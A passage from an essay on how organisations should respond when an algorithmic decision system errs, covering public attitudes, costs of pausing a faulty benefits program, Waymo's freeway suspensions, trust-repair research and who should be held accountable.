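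Respondents preferred humans on average, but they were also divided. About a third of those who compared a human judge with an algorithm believed that algorithms were both fairer and better at keeping crime down in real life, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent believed the same of humans and chose the human 63 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent preference for human judgement may therefore reflect a belief about accuracy that respondents already held and kept after seeing the figures.

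The two experiments seem to conflict on bias. Bias did the most damage in Schiff's experiment, but the gap between the two groups' error rates mattered least to Bansak and Paulson's respondents. In the court setting, they valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as cutting wrongful jailing by three points for everyone. When asked directly, though, about a quarter named fairness as their top priority, more than named a low rate of wrongful decisions.

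The most likely reason is that Schiff's participants read about bias on its own, while Bansak and Paulson's had to give something up to reduce it. They also had to calculate the gap by subtraction, which may have made it easy to overlook, although graduates and people who took longer over the survey gave it no more weight. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, that support for algorithms designed to even out results between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. An organisation should not take this as permission to keep running a discriminatory system, which may be unlawful even if the public would accept it.

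Bansak and Paulson's respondents were choosing a decision-maker from scratch, and none of the profiles described one that had just caused a scandal or was due to be repaired in ten days. The experiment is still good evidence that people respond to error rates when they can see them. An organisation deciding whether to pause its system needs to know the fallback's error rate as much as the system's.

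### Comparing the costs of continuing and pausing

Suppose the invented agency also has a program that decides 1,000 new applications for housing support each day. After a bad update, it gets 8 per cent of them wrong. A repair will take ten days and cut the error rate to 3 per cent. The agency's staff can decide 400 applications a day and get 5 per cent wrong. Each wrong decision counts as 100 and each day that an applicant waits counts as d, on whatever scale the agency uses to add up hardship and the work of putting things right.

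If the program continues, it makes 80 errors a day, or 800 over the ten days, at a cost of 80,000.

If the agency pauses the program completely, staff make 20 errors a day, which cost 20,000 over the ten days. They leave 600 applications undecided each day, so 6,000 are waiting when the repair is finished. The repaired program gets 3 per cent of those wrong, which costs another 18,000. The first day's 600 applicants wait ten days, the next day's wait nine, and so on down to one day:

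600 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 33,000 days of waiting

The full pause therefore does 38,000 + 33,000d of harm. This is less than the harm of continuing only if 33,000d is below 42,000, or d is below about 1.27. That means a day's wait must do less than about 1.3 per cent of the harm of a wrong decision. This may be true for a parking permit application, but it is unlikely for housing support if the applicant is about to be evicted.

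The agency has two better options, both of which keep the program running for some of the applications.

| Response during the ten-day repair | Wrong decisions | Days of waiting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 800 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Pause completely | 380 | 33,000 | 38,000 + 33,000d |
| Send any 400 cases a day to staff | 680 | 0 | 68,000 |
| Send the 200 affected cases a day to staff | 340 | 0 | 34,000 |

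Even if nobody knows where the fault lies, the agency can give staff 400 randomly chosen applications and leave the other 600 to the program. Nobody waits, and the cost falls from 80,000 to 68,000. As long as staff are available and more accurate than the faulty program, leaving everything to the program is never the cheapest choice. A full pause costs less than this split only if d is below about 0.91.

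The biggest saving comes from finding the fault. Suppose it affects only 200 recognisable applications a day, such as those from people paid every four weeks, and the program gets the usual 3 per cent of the other 800 wrong. Those 800 then produce 24 of the 80 daily errors, and the 200 produce the other 56, an error rate of 28 per cent. Sending only the 200 to staff leaves 10 errors among them and 24 among the rest. The total cost is 34,000, which is less than the cost of a full pause even if waiting costs nothing.

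A crude rule for recognising the affected applications can be good enough if it catches all of them. Staff have time for 400 applications a day, so a rule that sends them 400, including all 200 affected ones, would cost 38,000, with no waiting. If the rule sends them only 200 a day and misses half of the affected ones, the cost rises to 59,000.

These sums depend heavily on how long the repair takes. For a repair lasting T days, continuing costs 8,000T and a full pause costs 3,800T + 300T(T + 1)d, so the pause is cheaper only if d is below 14/(T + 1). This limit falls from 3.5 for a three-day repair to about 0.45 for a thirty-day one, because the queue keeps growing and the people already in it wait longer. An agency that pauses for a three-day repair and finds on the third day that it needs a month should recalculate.

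The figure of 1.27 also holds only if the repaired program clears the backlog at once. If staff have to clear it at 400 applications a day while the program handles new ones, that takes another 15 days. The full pause then costs 50,000 + 75,000d, which is less than the cost of continuing only if d is below 0.4.

The calculation leaves out staff wages, the other work that staff put aside, and people who were deterred from applying. It also treats every error as equally harmful, although wrongly refusing a family help with rent may do far more damage than wrongly paying someone for an extra week. And it assumes that an undecided case hurts the applicant, which is true of new claims but not of fraud checks. The case for a full pause is much stronger when a program suspends payments, because honest claimants go on being paid during the pause and the cost of waiting is public money lost to undetected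 fraud.

### Pausing part of a system

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has twice in 2026 stopped using its system on freeways while continuing to use it on city streets. It first did so in May, after several cars had driven into stretches of freeway closed for construction. The company said it was updating its software and expected to resume soon, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it reported a recall of 3,871 driving systems to the federal road safety regulator because their software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). Freeway rides later resumed, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

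The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and again the next day, when another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides across the United States to evaluate the cars' performance, according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, while continuing city rides.

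If a software fault causes incidents near San Francisco, it makes sense to stop cars in Phoenix that share the fault, though it would be odd to stop them because of one bad human driver. People who expect one algorithm to fail because a different one has failed may be overgeneralising, but an operator is not overgeneralising when it expects the same program to fail in another city.

Waymo's pause was also wider than the fault. The cars mainly had trouble with construction zones, but the company took them off freeways entirely. A narrower pause would have required keeping the cars out of construction zones, and the defect was that they failed to recognise closed ones. A partial pause only works if the organisation can identify the affected cases by a method that does not share the fault. Waymo can use a map to tell freeways from city streets, and the benefits agency can use payroll records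 to see how often a claimant is paid, without relying on the program's assessment of the claim.

In defence of its overall record, the company claims an 82 per cent cut in crashes causing injury compared with human drivers, Potter reports. A spokesperson added that the incident on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. Neither point shows that the cars were safe around road workers. An average can look good even when results are poor in some cases, as with the agency's overall error rate of 8 per cent, which was 28 per cent among 200 applications. The company's average is a reasonable argument for keeping the city service open, but a weak one for sending the cars back onto freeways.

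### Who has stopped systems in practice

Owners of faulty systems have often withdrawn them under pressure, sometimes from a minority of the public. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found a common sequence. Somebody discovers a harm, critics gather and publicise evidence, they confront the owner, the owner or an authority makes a decision, and the system goes out of use. The stages can repeat or overlap. Some owners gave up a system within hours of the discovery, while others held out for years. The researchers relied on public records, so they could not rule out private motives such as shareholder pressure or poor financial forecasts.

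Arkansas introduced an algorithm called RUGS to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and many lost hours they depended on. One recipient, whose cut nobody at the state could explain, wrote to ask officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessments by people. Officials resisted, and the algorithm lasted three years, until a state court invalidated it after a campaign by recipients, their lawyers and journalists. The case shows what some of the people harmed wanted and what a court required, but not what most people in Arkansas thought.

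In 2020, the government scrapped A-level grades set by an algorithm in England and used teachers' predictions instead. The pandemic had prevented pupils from sitting the exams, which decide most university places, and the algorithm had marked down more than a third of the results. The government also faced at least three legal challenges, according to ITPro's *Half of UK adults don't trust computer algorithms*.

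After the government changed course, a poll by BCS, a professional body for people who work in computing, found that 53 per cent of UK adults did not trust algorithms to make decisions about them, and that only 7 per cent trusted the education sector to use them. The poll came too late to have caused that change. Without an earlier poll for comparison, it also cannot show that the exam grades caused the distrust. Trust was just as low for algorithms in social services and the armed forces, which had nothing to do with exam grades. Distrust may have spread from one failed system to others, as in Longoni's experiments, or people may never have liked algorithms making decisions about them. The headline questions did not cover whether the government should have withdrawn the algorithm, repaired it, or let pupils choose the better of two grades.

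In a 2020 statewide referendum, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Bansak and Paulson describe an opposition campaign that cost roughly $10 million and portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The vote does not measure algorithm aversion very well, because rejecting the algorithm also meant keeping cash bail, which some voters may have wanted. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the conclusion, drawn from the conjoint experiment, that voters care little about fairness. In a referendum campaign, people hear the accusation of bias many times and may never see a table of error rates.

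An organisation judging public opinion after an error should consider lawsuits and polls separately. A lawsuit can succeed on behalf of a few people whom most voters have never heard of, and it should if the system broke the law. Widespread distrust of algorithms in a poll is not enough to decide what the organisation should do with its own system.

### Legal duties to stop

Organisations are sometimes legally required to act. Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, for example, obliges providers, without waiting for an order, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaches the Act's requirements. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new users, while a recall deals with systems that customers already have. Some errors do not breach the Act's requirements, so they do not trigger this duty.

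The duty does not apply to benefits software until 2 December 2027. Before then, other law, such as data protection and administrative law, determines whether an agency in the EU must stop using it.

The California order against Waymo differs because a regulator made the decision. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and pointed out that restrictions and corrections after similar incidents in May had not prevented the new ones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). It changed the company's permit without revoking it, so the city service could continue. The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that this means proving the cars can reliably detect and respond to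 construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has given no date for a decision.

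## Repairing the system and showing that the repair worked

Like Waymo in California, any organisation that stops a faulty system has to repair it and then convince others that the repair works. People may doubt a repair that works or trust one that doesn't.

### Whether software is easier to fix than people

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan is optimistic about repairing the system. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he compared two studies of racial discrimination that he had co-written, one about hiring managers and the other about a computer program.

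In their hiring study, Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, randomly giving half of them distinctively Black names and half distinctively white names. The résumés with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks. The researchers spent months collecting advertisements, faxing applications and setting up voicemail before they had anything to analyse. Their result was an average across employers, so it could not show that any particular firm had discriminated.

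The second study examined a program that American health systems used to find the sickest patients and offer them extra help. It had affected roughly 100 million people. The program rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients, and removing this bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received the help. The designers had measured sickness by health care spending, but the United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are just as ill.

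Finding this bias required statistics but no undercover work. The researchers could see what the program would do with each of several hundred thousand patients and compare the results by race. They and the manufacturer each built a prototype that removed the bias. Many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help to build a fairer version. Mullainathan saw no such remedy for the hiring managers. He wrote that training people to notice their unconscious prejudices appears to have a modest effect at best.

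The comparison is persuasive about prejudice but less so about ordinary mistakes, where a single officer may well be easier to correct than a program. An officer at the invented benefits agency who misunderstands four-weekly pay is not attached to that mistake and needs only a short explanation. To correct the program, the agency has to specify a change, test it and release it, perhaps through a supplier who charges for the work.

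Mullainathan also compared one program with a whole labour market. Researchers cannot reform thousands of employers, but a single employer who discovers a biased recruiter can reassign or dismiss that person.

### What a repair depends on

The health program was a favourable case because the researchers had the data they needed and identified the cause correctly, and the manufacturer was willing to change its product. An agency that has bought its program may lack that data if the contract keeps the formula secret. Mullainathan's own optimism depended on regulation that the United States did not have. He wanted developers to store all the data they used to build and test a program, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine it. He noted that financial firms already keep and report similar records without giving up their commercial secrets.

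The diagnosis can go wrong because a program may work exactly as designed. The health program could have predicted spending very accurately and still misjudged who was sick. Refitting it on the records of another million patients would only have improved its predictions of spending, so the designers had to change what it predicted.

Past decisions can be as misleading a guide as past spending. *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?* (Callahan, 2024) reports that in 2015 Amazon tested a program that favoured résumés that appeared to come from men and marked down those from women, and soon scrapped it. Carey Morewedge, a marketing professor at Boston University, told Callahan that any gender bias in the program came from Amazon's managers. If the program learned from their hiring decisions, retraining it on their more recent ones would probably have brought the bias back.

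The benefits agency could make a similar mistake if it built its fraud program to predict which claims its officers would suspend. Officers suspend fraudulent claims, but they also suspend the claims of honest people who miss a letter, so the program would learn to flag both. Correcting its wage calculations would not help. The agency would need a new target, such as overpayments that officers had confirmed after hearing from the claimant. The agency's managers would have to choose that target, and a programmer who receives only a list of wrong suspensions may never raise the issue with them.

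Mullainathan concluded that the manufacturer of the health program did not intend the bias. A system's owners have less reason to cooperate when an error saves them money or when they fear that admitting it will lead to compensation claims. Officials in Arkansas defended their home-care algorithm for three years, until a court stopped them.

One advantage of software is that people seem readier to see faults in it than in themselves. Callahan describes nine experiments by Morewedge, Begüm Çeliktutan and Romain Cadario, with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings, whose hosts had distinctively white or African American names. They then judged whether race had influenced a set of ratings. Everyone saw their own ratings, but for some people these were labelled as an algorithm's or another person's. People found more bias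 when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to correct those they attributed to an algorithm, which reduced the actual bias.

However, they saw just as much bias in ratings they attributed to other people. The experiments therefore show that people are blind to their own bias, not that they judge a program more critically than a colleague. The results suggest that agency officers who would deny treating claimants unfairly might recognise that unfairness in a program that had learned from their decisions.

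### Whether people believe in a repair

Many people believe the opposite of what Mullainathan does. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) asked 200 Americans recruited online how much humans and algorithms can learn and improve while doing a task. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants on average rated humans 5.78 and algorithms 4.60 for recommending medical treatment, and 5.54 and 4.69 for predicting personality traits. In a second study, people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had assessed personality correctly 80 per cent of the time. They rated the psychologist more capable of learning from mistakes (5.77 to 4.48) and trusted the psychologist slightly more.

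If people assume that software cannot improve, they have a reason to replace it after an error, and showing them an improvement might change their minds. Sun and Cryder reported early evidence of this in their 2020 conference poster, where they found more trust in corrected algorithms than in corrected humans. In their first study, 302 people read a story in which an algorithm made an error and corrected it, a human did so, or neither erred. Everyone then chose between the algorithm and its human counterpart. When neither had erred, 28 per cent chose the algorithm. That share was 33 per cent after the algorithm had corrected its error, a difference that could be due to chance, and 56 per cent after the human had done so.

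The corrected algorithm thus kept its support, while the corrected human lost a good deal. But no group in this study read about an uncorrected error, so we cannot tell from the figures how much the correction itself achieved. It may have restored the algorithm's reputation, or the error may have done little damage in the first place. Two-thirds of participants still preferred the human to the corrected algorithm.

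Sun and Cryder repeated the design with 761 people and stories from six fields. This time, people were more likely to choose the algorithm after a corrected error by either the human or the algorithm than when neither had erred. The odds rose by about 57 per cent after the human's corrected error and 63 per cent after the algorithm's. If 28 per cent would otherwise have chosen the algorithm, these increases would bring the share to about 38 and 39 per cent. The algorithm's gain after its own error is surprising, but people may have taken the correction as a sign that someone was looking after it.

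The third study came closer to isolating the effect of correction. The 476 participants predicted the incomes of ten Americans, with a bonus for accuracy, and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. Some saw both themselves and the algorithm err, some saw both err and then learn, and the rest saw neither err. People were less likely to choose the algorithm after seeing it err, but not when both had learned from their errors. Because the participants improved along with the algorithm, the study did not test the effect of repairing the algorithm alone. The poster reporting the study omits much of the detail needed to check the results, and no full paper appears to have followed.

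Reich and colleagues provide firmer evidence from seven preregistered studies with about 2,500 participants. In one study, some people read only that an algorithm had been right 80 per cent of the time, while others read that its accuracy had risen from 60 to 70 to 80 per cent over its first year. Trust in the algorithm averaged 4.48 out of 7 in the first group and 5.00 in the second, which was about the same as trust in a psychologist. Showing that the psychologist had improved made no difference, presumably because people already expected psychologists to improve.

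A further 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality, and expected a chance of a small bonus if they picked the more accurate one. Of those given no information about either, 26.7 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 50.5 per cent of those who saw its record of 80 per cent accuracy and 66.3 per cent of those who saw its record improving. No group saw a record for the psychologist, so some participants may have preferred the option they knew something about. Even so, an organisation that publishes its system's accuracy may gain support before it can show any improvement.

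The most worrying result in the series was that participants chose software more often when its name suggested that it could learn, even though they saw no evidence that it did. Reich and colleagues let them judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to the software. When the researchers called the software an "algorithm", 43.6 per cent chose it, compared with 66.7 per cent when they called it a "machine learning algorithm".

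### Watching a system improve

Most of these studies had participants read about an improvement, but *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) let them watch one. Its 452 participants played managers forecasting the number of calls to a call centre. They practised for eight rounds, most of them alongside an adviser described as either an industry expert or prediction software, and saw the true number after each round. Some advisers stayed about equally accurate throughout, while others improved from an error of 12 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, the same level at which the steady advisers finished.

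In the ninth round, which counted towards their pay, participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight = (revised forecast − first forecast) ÷ (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecast 5,000 calls, heard 6,000 from the adviser and settled on 5,400 gave the advice a weight of 40 per cent. The table shows the average weights.

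| What participants had seen | Human adviser | Software adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the adviser's record | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Errors without improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Errors that shrank | 54.9% | 63.6% |

The steady software lost nearly half its influence after participants saw it err. The software that improved kept most of its influence, although its average error over the eight rounds was larger, at 6.3 per cent against 5.5. Participants apparently cared more about whether the software was improving than about its average error. The effect of improvement on trust in the software is a more secure finding than the differences between humans and software. The gap between them in the middle row was only marginally significant, and the gaps in the other two rows could be due to chance.

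Repairing a systematic error is somewhat different from gradually getting better at forecasting. The benefits program's wrong suspensions would stop as soon as someone corrected its rule. Someone at the agency, rather than the program itself, learns from the mistakes and rewrites the program. The agency should describe the repair that way, even if more people would like to hear that the program learned.

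People who use a system regularly may also need less persuading than people who only read a story about one. *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* draws on 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients. Patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake, but by less than they increased their use after making a mistake themselves. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people favoured humans when making a single decision, as in the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, but favoured algorithms when making repeated decisions. Someone who doses insulin every day has many chances to see a system recover, whereas a claimant whose rent money stops has had one experience of the benefits program and did not choose to use it.

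*Assessing Policy Updates (2025)* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) for the finding that merely telling users about an update can help to restore trust after a failure. An organisation could therefore regain trust by announcing an update that did not fix the problem.

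### Apologies, explanations and promises

Organisations usually say something about an error before they can show that they have repaired the system. Most research on what they should say concerns robots and chatbots that address their own users, so it applies only loosely to an agency writing to claimants. *When Robots Say No (2025)* describes a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also describes experiments in which robots failed repeatedly and none of these four responses fully restored trust. The repeated failures may have left no time for trust to recover.

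*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics (2025)* reports an experiment that measured trust in a robot before it failed, after the failure and after an apology. People's opinion of how the robot communicated recovered strongly, but their opinion of its competence recovered only in part. An apology seems to improve people's view of a system's manners more than their confidence that its work will be right next time.

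People may also accept an apology less readily from software than from a person. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by an AI consultancy, describes two experiments in which participants received accurate estimates from an AI or a human expert, followed by one large error. After an apology, the weight they gave to advice had still fallen by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. A plain apology by the AI did not repair trust. When participants estimated physical weights, which have a right answer, an apology that blamed outside causes worked better than one that admitted the AI's own limitations.

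Earlier work suggests that how well an apology restores trust depends on how human the software seems. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested 193 people in an investment game with an AI adviser. Apologies restored trust better when a human-like adviser blamed itself or a machine-like adviser blamed something else.

An organisation should be very cautious about using this result. One outside cause in the experiments was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. When an agency chooses its program's data, a gap in that data is the agency's fault. Blaming circumstances might keep claimants' trust for a while, but it would mislead them about who could have prevented the error.

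Explanations do better than apologies in some recent experiments. TU Dortmund, a German university, summarises one in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed and then tried to make amends. Human-like responses and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. A survey of trust alone would not have shown this difference.

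*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. The chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who wanted to solve problems, invented an academic reference, or given the wrong time for a booking. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. However, they preferred sympathy for the biased career advice and had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference. Every apology came with the same successful correction, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology can substitute for a repair.

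Promises are riskier, because a later failure breaks them. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It) (2026)* cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. It also cites evidence that even an imperfect repair attempt earns a robot more trust than doing nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI (2026)*, another study of robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. After a first error, the benefits agency would be wiser to write that it has stopped using the wage rule than to promise that wrong suspensions will never happen again.

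Showing that a system has improved appears to achieve more than any of these responses. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which showing improvement raised trust above its starting level, while no wording fully restored trust after repeated failures.

Sen and Lee compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The chatbot corrected itself, an expert chatbot corrected it, or a web page did. All three changed the beliefs of the 120 participants about equally well. But people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert chatbot's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to credibility, but their experiment had no group in which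 the error went uncorrected, so it shows only that self-correction leaves credibility higher than the other two methods do.

Admitting mistakes early also seems to help. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant guided people through building LEGO cars. Participants trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt at repair, and early admissions tended to work better. But admissions also alert some people to errors they would otherwise have missed. In *CRiDiT (2026)*, a very small study, trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three, possibly because those three revealed a flaw the participant had not noticed. Such a fall in trust does not justify hiding errors, since the people who had not noticed the flaw were trusting the system too much.

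### When the error happens and how bad it is

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 participants to imagine themselves as either military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, much as the benefits program flags honest claimants. The researchers varied whether this false alarm was severe or minor, and whether it came first, last or at a random point. All participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 at the end.

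Trust averaged 3.03 after a severe error and 3.27 after a minor one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences were clear only among the military operators, whose trust was about 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. Among the moderators, neither timing nor severity made a significant difference.

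Several participants who saw an early error wrote that the later correct answers had changed their minds. One had first thought the system was a bad tool but came to see it as a "surprisingly really good AI tool". Others, especially in the military story, thought that a system that had made one serious mistake could make another, however well it had done since. Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, so they did not track how each person's trust fell and recovered. A final error may do more damage because it is freshest in memory, or because no correct answers follow to offset it.

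After a minor error, a run of correct decisions from the restarted system will probably win back some trust. After a severe one, good results may not be enough for people who care more about the worst outcome than the average. Freel and colleagues also warn that designers could exploit the effect of timing by arranging for a system's good results to come last. An agency could similarly time its announcement to a good month.

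### What counts as proof of a repair

People's trust in a system is a poor test of whether it has been repaired, because a new name or a notice of an update can raise that trust. An organisation needs evidence that would convince someone who doubted the repair, and the obvious place to start is the cases that went wrong.

The benefits agency can run the repaired program on the 2,000 claims it wrongly suspended, and the program should clear them all. A program that ignored everyone on four-weekly pay would also pass this test, but it would miss every four-weekly claimant who was hiding a second job. The test should therefore include confirmed frauds that the program should still catch, honest claims that the programmers have not seen, and claims that could trigger similar errors, such as those from people paid fortnightly, who have three paydays in some months.

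Software allows a further test that would be almost impossible with a human officer. The agency can copy a monthly-paid claimant's record, divide the same annual wage into four-weekly payments, and leave everything else unchanged. If the program flags the copy but not the original, the fault is still there. Mullainathan and Bertrand had to invent job applicants to make this kind of controlled comparison.

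A program can get every claim in a small sample right and still make errors on others. If it still gets a share p of such claims wrong, the chance that it gets all n randomly chosen claims right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 100 claims without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or 60 of the 2,000 households. After 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or six households.

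The agency also has to check whether the repair has introduced new errors. It can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims and examine every claim on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 260, and reviewers find that the new version is right on 200 and the old version on 60. The repair has corrected 200 errors and created 60, a net reduction of 140. If most of those 60 claimants have seasonal jobs, the agency has replaced one systematic error with another. A model that continues to learn after its release can develop new errors at any time, so the agency would need to repeat this test regularly.

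An outside check guards against an organisation's natural wish to find that its repair has worked. Outsiders found both the bias in the health program and the flaws in Epic's sepsis model. To check a repair, they need the old and new versions, the records behind both, and the freedom to choose their own test cases. The public seems to want this kind of supervision too. *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm*, a survey of 705 people about harm such as discrimination by a company's AI, found that people wanted both to mend relations with the company and to see AI regulated. Sen and Lee's results suggest that the organisation should announce and correct its own error first, then ask outsiders to check the correction.

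Finally, the organisation should publish error rates from before and after the repair, using the same definition of an error and enough cases to support the comparison. Suppose the agency checks 100 decisions from each period and finds that errors have fallen from 8 per cent to 3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the program may not have improved at all. With 1,000 decisions from each period and the same error rates, the interval would run from about 3 to 7 points. The agency should also report the rate for the affected group separately, because a high error rate among 2,000 households may barely change the average for 50,000.

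The two periods must also be comparable. If most of the affected claimants are paid on the same Fridays, nearly all the wrong suspensions will fall in the one month of the year with two paydays, and the program will make few in the other eleven even if nobody has repaired it. To show that the repair worked, the agency would have to wait for the next month with two paydays or run the repaired program on the records of the last one.

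## Deciding who answers for the error

People can still be dissatisfied after a program has been repaired and passes every test. If the invented benefits agency announces that it has corrected its wage rule, a claimant who nearly lost her flat may still ask what will happen to whoever was responsible.

If an officer had made the mistake, the organisation could have responded by dismissing them. Dismissal prevents a person from repeating the error and punishes them by taking away their wage and marking what they did as wrong. Repairing a program prevents the error from recurring but doesn't punish the program, which suffers nothing from the repair.

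An employer can also separate preventing a repeat from punishing the person responsible. Moving an officer from payroll checks to interviews prevents a repeat with little punishment, while a formal warning punishes the officer but leaves them in the same role. Punishment may also deter others. Officers who see a colleague dismissed for ignoring files may read their own more carefully, whereas correcting the wage rule does little to discourage the next manager from releasing an untested program.

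### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argued that autonomous machines will leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch he calls a retribution gap. He cites psychological evidence that people who learn of a harm look for a culprit, and want a punishment that fits the culprit's blame more than one that would deter others. He expects that machines will cause more harm as they do more work, and that often neither the machines nor their makers will be fitting targets for punishment.

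He doubts that machines can deserve punishment because they probably lack the necessary beliefs, intentions and sensitivity to moral reasons. He holds that their makers deserve it only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A machine that learns may behave in ways its makers could not have expected. If a large team built it, each member's share of the blame may also be tiny compared with the harm.

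Danaher considers compensation an easier problem. The law can hold an organisation strictly liable, meaning it must pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay instead. Victims can then receive money even if nobody deserves punishment.

His argument concerns machines that act with a good deal of independence, but the agency's program does not. Somebody wrote the wage rule and somebody approved it. Each of them may have made a small, understandable mistake, and then nobody deserves retribution. The same would be true of an officer who made the error because they had never heard of four-weekly pay. Innocent mistakes leave a retribution gap whoever makes them, though it is easier to blame an officer who doesn't deserve it.

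One proposal for closing the gap borrows the military idea of command responsibility: senior managers would answer for any autonomous machine their company released, as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher accepts that this could make companies more careful, and that holding managers responsible would be fairer if they knew the rule in advance. But he cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed the Japanese general for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and did not know about the crimes. A strict rule can punish people who do not deserve it, but relaxing it may reopen the gap. A strict rule could also delay useful machines, such as safer cars.

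Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that wanting to punish someone is not evidence that punishment is right. He draws on an evolutionary account in which anger developed because punishing wrongdoers had useful effects, such as deterring them. On this account, people would feel that wrongdoers deserved to suffer whether or not they did, so the feeling cannot justify punishment for its own sake. Kraaijeveld thinks people should control this urge when a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame, much as they should an unconscious prejudice. He describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018.

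Kraaijeveld's argument removes one reason for believing in retribution, but it does not prove that nobody ever deserves punishment. The agency will also still have to deal with angry claimants, whatever philosophers conclude. Danaher warns that people who want a culprit may settle for a scapegoat, and that they may lose respect for a legal system that never finds anyone to blame.

### Whether software is easier to hold to account

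The writer Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, rejects the popular slogan, apparently from an old IBM presentation, that a computer can never be held accountable. He argues that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and often a poor one, and that people have more effective means with computers. They can monitor a driverless car constantly and keep it off the road while they reprogram it, but nobody would accept such treatment of a human driver.

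Masley's example is a Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers leave before anyone can read their number plate, whereas a Waymo car has the company's name on its side.

This is a good argument about preventing errors, as long as the people who can inspect and change the system are willing to do so. Claimants cannot read or correct the agency's code, and officials who could may defend it instead, as they did in Arkansas.

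Inspecting a program may also show what went wrong without showing who allowed it. An investigator might learn from the code that the program compares wages by calendar month, but not that a manager had read 30 complaints about it and done nothing. To find that out, the investigator needs emails, test reports and a record of who approved the release. Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability.

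Another difficulty, which a reader raised in a comment below Masley's essay, is that an AI system asked to explain itself may produce a plausible story unrelated to how it reached its decision. A driver explaining an accident may misremember, but still draws on what they were thinking. This difficulty matters little for a written wage rule, which an auditor can read, but more for a model that has learned from data.

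### Less blame, but more pressure to act

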